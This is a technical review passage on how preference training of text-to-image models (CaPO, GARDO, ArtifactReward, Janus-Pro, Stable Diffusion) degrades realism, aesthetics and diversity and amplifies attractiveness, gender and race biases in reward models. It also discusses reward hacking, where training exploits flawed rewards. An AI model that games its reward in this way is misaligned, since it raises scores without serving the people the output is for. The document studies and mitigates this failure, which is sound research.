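Preference training can improve a model's scores on its rewards while making it worse at something else. When the loss appears as a conflict between two rewards, frontier selection can take both into account. Neither calibration nor frontier selection responds to losses that no reward measures.

### Prompt match against appearance

The experiment in which Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP alone shows how the damage builds up. The table gives the change in each average score since the start of training:

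| Training step | CLIP | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

CLIP and ICT measure how well an image matches its prompt, while HPS and HP estimate how much people like the image. Over the first 200 steps, prompt match improved with almost no drop in the preference scores. Over the last 100 steps, CLIP rose another 0.7 points and HP fell 3.4. Stopping at step 200 would have kept nearly half of the CLIP gain and avoided almost all of the HP loss.

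The percentages probably understate the loss. HP started at 0.78, so its 4.38% fall is about 0.034, roughly 30 times the standard deviation of 0.0011 among 50 images that the same team scored for a single prompt. CLIP rose by about 0.021, less than its usual spread of 0.03 or 0.04 within a prompt. These spreads come from just a few prompts, but they suggest a modest gain in prompt match and a large loss in appearance.

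Training on CLIP makes images less appealing because the CLIP score rises with any change that brings the image closer to the text, including changes that people find ugly. Training on an aesthetic reward weakens prompt match instead, as it did for SDXL when CaPO used VILA alone.

Calibrating the CLIP scores would not have prevented the damage, because calibration doesn't change the order of the images. Adding a second reward for appearance and using frontier selection is more likely to prevent it. CaPO's models improved on all three rewards when trained on all three. The rewards can still conflict, though. POCA's frontier selection improved spelling but gave slightly lower aesthetic scores than a weighted sum.

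### Realism

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, an image generator, on several rewards and looked at what went wrong under each:

| Training reward | What it measures | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Human preference | Oversaturated colors, poorer layout and objects |
| Grounding DINO | Whether a detector finds the requested objects | Plain scenes centered on the objects, with duplicated or distorted shapes |
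| ORM | Whether a fine-tuned vision-language model thinks the image fits the prompt | Much the same as with Grounding DINO |
| HPS and Grounding DINO together | Both | Colors still oversaturated |

All four versions also produced structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Combining two rewards made training more stable, but HPS still dominated the result. The combination also didn't reliably penalize deformed objects, because neither reward does so on its own. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs of clean and defective images described earlier. A widely used aesthetic score was higher for the clean image only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

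Frontier selection can make this worse. Hong and colleagues report scores for four of the pairs, and in all four the defective image scores higher on HPS and at least as high on Grounding DINO and ORM. The defective image therefore dominates the clean one, so FRS could never choose the clean image as a winner. The four pairs are illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

Their remedy, ArtifactReward, scores an image by the probability that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. Hong and colleagues left the model unchanged and used about 200 labeled images to search automatically for a better wording of the question. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied on 2, for an accuracy of 80%. The best existing reward they tested reached 68%.

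They then added it to the other rewards during training. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o grades the images:

| Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
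| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| All three | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

HPS alone made images more attractive and less realistic. ArtifactReward more than reversed the loss of realism but removed most of the aesthetic gain. Some of that gain came from exaggerated color, so viewers may not mind losing it. HPS and Grounding DINO together made images slightly more realistic than the original model's, so combining rewards helped more than is apparent from the pictures alone.

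With the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version, by contrast, every reward raised the realism score, which started at only 0.355. HPS raised it to 0.452, and adding ArtifactReward raised it further, to 0.576. Training can apparently make a weak model's images more realistic overall even as it introduces new defects.

Diffusion models have the same problem as Janus-Pro, which is not a diffusion model. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *GARDO* that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds when they trained it with GRPO to draw legible text. The problem also occurs in training on fixed pairs. *Diffusion-SDPO* shows images from ordinary Diffusion-DPO becoming oversaturated or distorted as training continues. CaPO could have the same problem, since neither its loss nor Diffusion-DPO's guarantees that the model gets better at denoising the winner.

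Adding ArtifactReward to CaPO as another reward would only partly solve the problem. In the four printed pairs, neither image would then dominate the other, so the defective one could still be a winner. A cutoff would work better. The clean images score between 0.75 and 0.91 on ArtifactReward and the defective ones between 0.27 and 0.48, so barring winners that score below 0.5 would exclude every defective image in these examples.

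### Why high rewards narrow the output

Even an accurate reward can reduce variety. Suppose a model produces four kinds of image equally often for a prompt, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. All four are good. The ideal model under a drift penalty weights each share by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which gives:

| Drift coefficient $\beta$ | Shares of the four kinds | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|
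| 1 | 29%, 26%, 24%, 21% | 3.98 |
| 0.1 | 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% for the first | 1.00 |

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove that, with no penalty, the model with the highest average reward produces only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but they prove a loss of variety. Even with a perfect reward, users would get the same image every time, though it would be the best one. Real training usually stops well before the model is reduced to one image per prompt.

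#### Measuring variety

The last column of the table is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. The Vendi score applies the same idea to real images, which don't fall into neat kinds. It takes a matrix of the similarities between every pair of images, divides the entries by the number of images, and takes the exponential of the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) describes the result as the effective number of different images. For four images, the score ranges from 1, when they are all the same, to 4, when they have nothing in common.

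A simpler measure is the average distance between the embeddings of two images for the same prompt. Recall measures how much of the original model's range of images the trained model still covers.

Both recall and FID penalize a deliberate change of style, even if the images remain just as varied. Jena and colleagues therefore propose a spectral distance. They calculate how widely each model's image features spread along each of their main directions, sort these spreads from largest to smallest, and add up the squared differences:

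$$\mathrm{SCD} = \sum_i \big(\lambda_i - \lambda'_i\big)^2$$

Here $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda'_i$ are the variances of the two models' features along their $i$-th main directions. If making every image brighter shifts all the features equally, the distance stays at zero. Because of the squares, the distance increases whether variety grows or shrinks, so it shows how much the spread has changed but not whether it has shrunk.

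#### How much variety models lose

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) trained SD1.5 on PickScore with two reinforcement learning methods. Both roughly halved the model's effective variety, as measured by the Vendi score, which fell from 79.0 to 39.2 with DDPO and to 36.9 with GRPO. Recall fell from 1.00 to about 0.2, and the CLIP score fell from 0.27 to 0.11, which suggests that the images barely matched their prompts. These runs took training further than any sensible developer would, so the losses are more severe than is typical.

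The sameness can also extend across prompts. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows trained models producing images with similar faces, styles, layouts and tones for a range of prompts. Comparing only images generated from the same prompt could miss this.

Training can raise a model's reward while keeping its images varied. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compared PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with LOOP, a version that judges each image against others for the same prompt. The comparison used an aesthetic reward and four animals as prompts. PPO had the lowest diversity on every prompt, while LOOP reached the highest reward and kept diversity high. Using more images per prompt improved both reward and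 diversity.

### Keeping variety during and after training

Jena and colleagues tested the usual drift penalty on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. It preserved variety, but the right strength differed greatly between the two models. SDXL gave good images at a penalty of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that setting and did best at 0.1. Testing each setting took 32 GPU hours.

They also argue against applying the penalty equally at every step, because this holds back the late steps, which improve detail, to protect the variety of compositions, which depends on the early steps.

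Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance, needs no further training. It mixes the predictions of the original and trained models while generating an image:

$$f_{\mathrm{AIG}} = \gamma(t)\, f_{\mathrm{base}} + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big) f_{\theta}$$

The weight $\gamma(t)$ starts at 1 and falls to 0, so the original model determines the composition and the trained model finishes the picture. In tests, this balanced reward and diversity better than the drift penalty or scaling back the trained weights. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people found the images more varied and better than those from the trained model alone, with no loss of prompt match. The main drawback is that steps using both predictions must run both models.

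CaPO's noise weighting makes the strongest initial push at the same early steps, so it may make compositions more alike. The weighting greatly improved CaPO's reward scores, but those scores are computed for one image at a time and don't measure similarity between images.

GARDO, from He and colleagues, acts during training and has three main parts:

- It applies the drift penalty only to suspicious images, about 10% of each batch. An image is suspicious if it beats far more of the batch on the training reward than on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but 30% on average on the others has a suspicion score of 0.65.
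- It replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model from time to time, so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress.
- It multiplies each above-average image's advantage by the distance to its nearest neighbor in the group. A near-copy of another good image earns almost nothing.

The results below are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 training steps, with GenEval as the training reward. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

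| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no drift penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, equal penalty on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity step | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

(The version with an equal penalty also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but leaving it out made little difference when there was no penalty.)

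GARDO matched the highest GenEval score and had more diversity than the original model. Its diversity step trains on much the same kind of distance that the diversity score measures, so some of the diversity gain was to be expected. Its HPSv3 score was still below the original model's, so GARDO reduced the loss of general quality but did not eliminate it. The equal penalty did better on HPSv3 but improved GenEval much less in the same number of steps.

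GARDO treats a large disagreement between an image's win rates on different rewards as a sign that the training reward may be wrong, whereas CaPO averages those win rates.

Neither calibration nor frontier selection preserves variety by itself. If the two best candidates for a prompt are nearly identical, both get high calibrated rewards and both can be winners. FRS draws several winners with different scores, but the images may still show similar things.

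A developer could add each image's distance from its nearest neighbor as another reward. FRS would then accept the most distant candidate as a possible winner, even if it was ugly, because no other image would score higher on distance. GARDO avoids this by rewarding difference only in images that are above average. CaPO also measures its candidates only once, before training, so a distance reward wouldn't change if the trained model later became repetitive.

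### Sexualized and stereotyped people

Image models had social biases before preference training. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) found stereotypes of gender and nationality in Stable Diffusion. Studies suggest that preference training can add to these biases through its prompts, raters and reward models.

SD1.5 made more harmful images after training on all of Pick-a-Pic but not after training on FiFA's filtered pairs, probably because prompts are one source of sexual content.

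Human raters bias preference data toward attractive faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated. Half were real photographs, so comparing the two photographs in a set largely removed differences in image quality. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked only about image quality, and the effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference. People rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

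A final test based on human votes can therefore miss this problem. In a simulated leaderboard built from the same rankings, attractive AI faces scored about 124 points higher than less attractive real ones.

The datasets also show gender and racial imbalances. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) looked at pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. In HPDv2, the data behind HPSv2, people favored men for 18 of 26 activities, while in Pick-a-Pic they favored women for 11 of 18. White people were the largest racial group among the preferred images, at 43% in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. Those percentages alone don't prove a preference, because the image generators may have drawn mostly White people.

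#### What the reward models favor

Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 faces and scored the 16,000 resulting images with five preference models. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of the models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, which may be because its instructions to raters put less emphasis on personal taste. Editing a face can change other things too, but HPSv3 also gave higher scores to more attractive people in real photographs, with a correlation of 0.35.

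In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race and gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest, even for prompts with negative descriptions such as "dishonest". VQAscore ranked White people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. CaPO trains on MPS and VQAscore, so at least two of its three rewards have a measured social bias.

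Abdel Magid and colleagues then kept three image models fixed and adjusted only the starting noise to raise these reward scores. When they optimized for PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. In another test, they started from noise that produced a person of a chosen race for a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor". After they optimized for HPS, a classifier labeled 89% of the initially non-White people as White, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP.

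This shows what the rewards favor, but adjusting the noise is not the same as training the model. Mannering and colleagues provide some evidence from training SD1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a separate face generator on PickScore. In both cases, the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. The face generator also turned many non-White faces into White ones.

The direction of the gender shift depends on the reward and the prompt. In the noise experiment, optimizing ImageReward changed more than 39% of the women into men. Cai and colleagues compared two video models with their preference-trained versions, using prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender. The share of men rose from 74% to 76% in the first model and from 88% to 92% in the second. With prompts that mentioned only "a person", the share of White people rose from 91% to 93% in the first and fell from 83% to 78% in the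 second. So preference training often moves an already unbalanced model further in some direction, but it doesn't always make images more female or more White.

Optimizing for a preference reward can also stop a model from following the prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the noise to raise the score from HPSv2.1, a reward model. The average predicted attractiveness of images from the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input, so it should have given the more attractive faces lower scores.

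#### Correcting a biased score

Calibration preserves these biases, and frontier selection can't remove them either if several rewards share them. If MPS and an aesthetic model both favor young, attractive faces, an image with such a face can dominate its rivals, and the agreement between the two models reflects this bias as well as image quality.

Mannering and colleagues correct the score before anyone uses it. They predict each face's attractiveness $A$ and adjust the reward model's score $S$:

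$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

The two coefficients, which are unrelated to the drift coefficient, are chosen so that $\hat S$ carries as little information as possible about $A$ while staying close to $S$. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a correction fitted on 1,000 images reduced HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 on 9,000 others. The correlation shrank for all 20 combinations of reward model and image generator, and was at most 0.11 afterward.

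A developer could apply this correction before calibration. But the test measured only scores, so it doesn't show how training on them would affect a model. The correction also depends on a predictor that reflects its own raters' ideas of beauty, and it doesn't address race or sexualized content.

### Would a drift penalty or another reward be enough?

A defender of CaPO can reply that calibration and frontier selection are only meant to combine the rewards a developer already has. On this view, a drift penalty would protect other qualities, and the developer could add a reward for any that still suffered.

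In GARDO's experiments, a uniform penalty on drift from the original model preserved nearly all of that model's diversity. DPO and CaPO already limit drift through $\beta$, yet Diffusion-DPO still produced distorted images, and SD1.5 became more likely to produce harmful ones after preference training.

A drift penalty reliably protects a quality only if the reward doesn't depend on it. Suppose a model draws doctors as men and women equally often, and the reward model scores the images of men 0.2 points higher on average. If the images are otherwise alike, the ideal model under the penalty draws men 55% of the time when the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, and 88% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1. A stronger penalty reduces this shift, but it also reduces the wanted improvements and keeps the model close to whatever stereotypes the original had.

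Adding ArtifactReward as a reward improved realism, and GARDO's diversity step worked in a similar way, but someone had to notice each problem first. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that any reward compresses many human aims into a few numbers, so good and bad outputs can get the same score. Training then tends to find the outputs that raise the score most easily. Adding a new reward corrects only one such flaw in the scoring.

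Each reward added to CaPO enlarges the frontiers, so adding one for every possible problem would make selection almost meaningless. A developer can avoid this by first applying minimum standards to exclude defective or unsafe images, then using the frontiers only for qualities that people would willingly trade against each other.

Minimum standards for single images can't protect variety or demographic balance, which are properties of a set of images. Protecting them requires a reward for the whole set. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier reinforcement learning study that used such a reward to encourage demographic balance. CaPO's fixed pairs come from the original model, so a developer using them would have to generate new sets of images during training to check whether the balance had changed.
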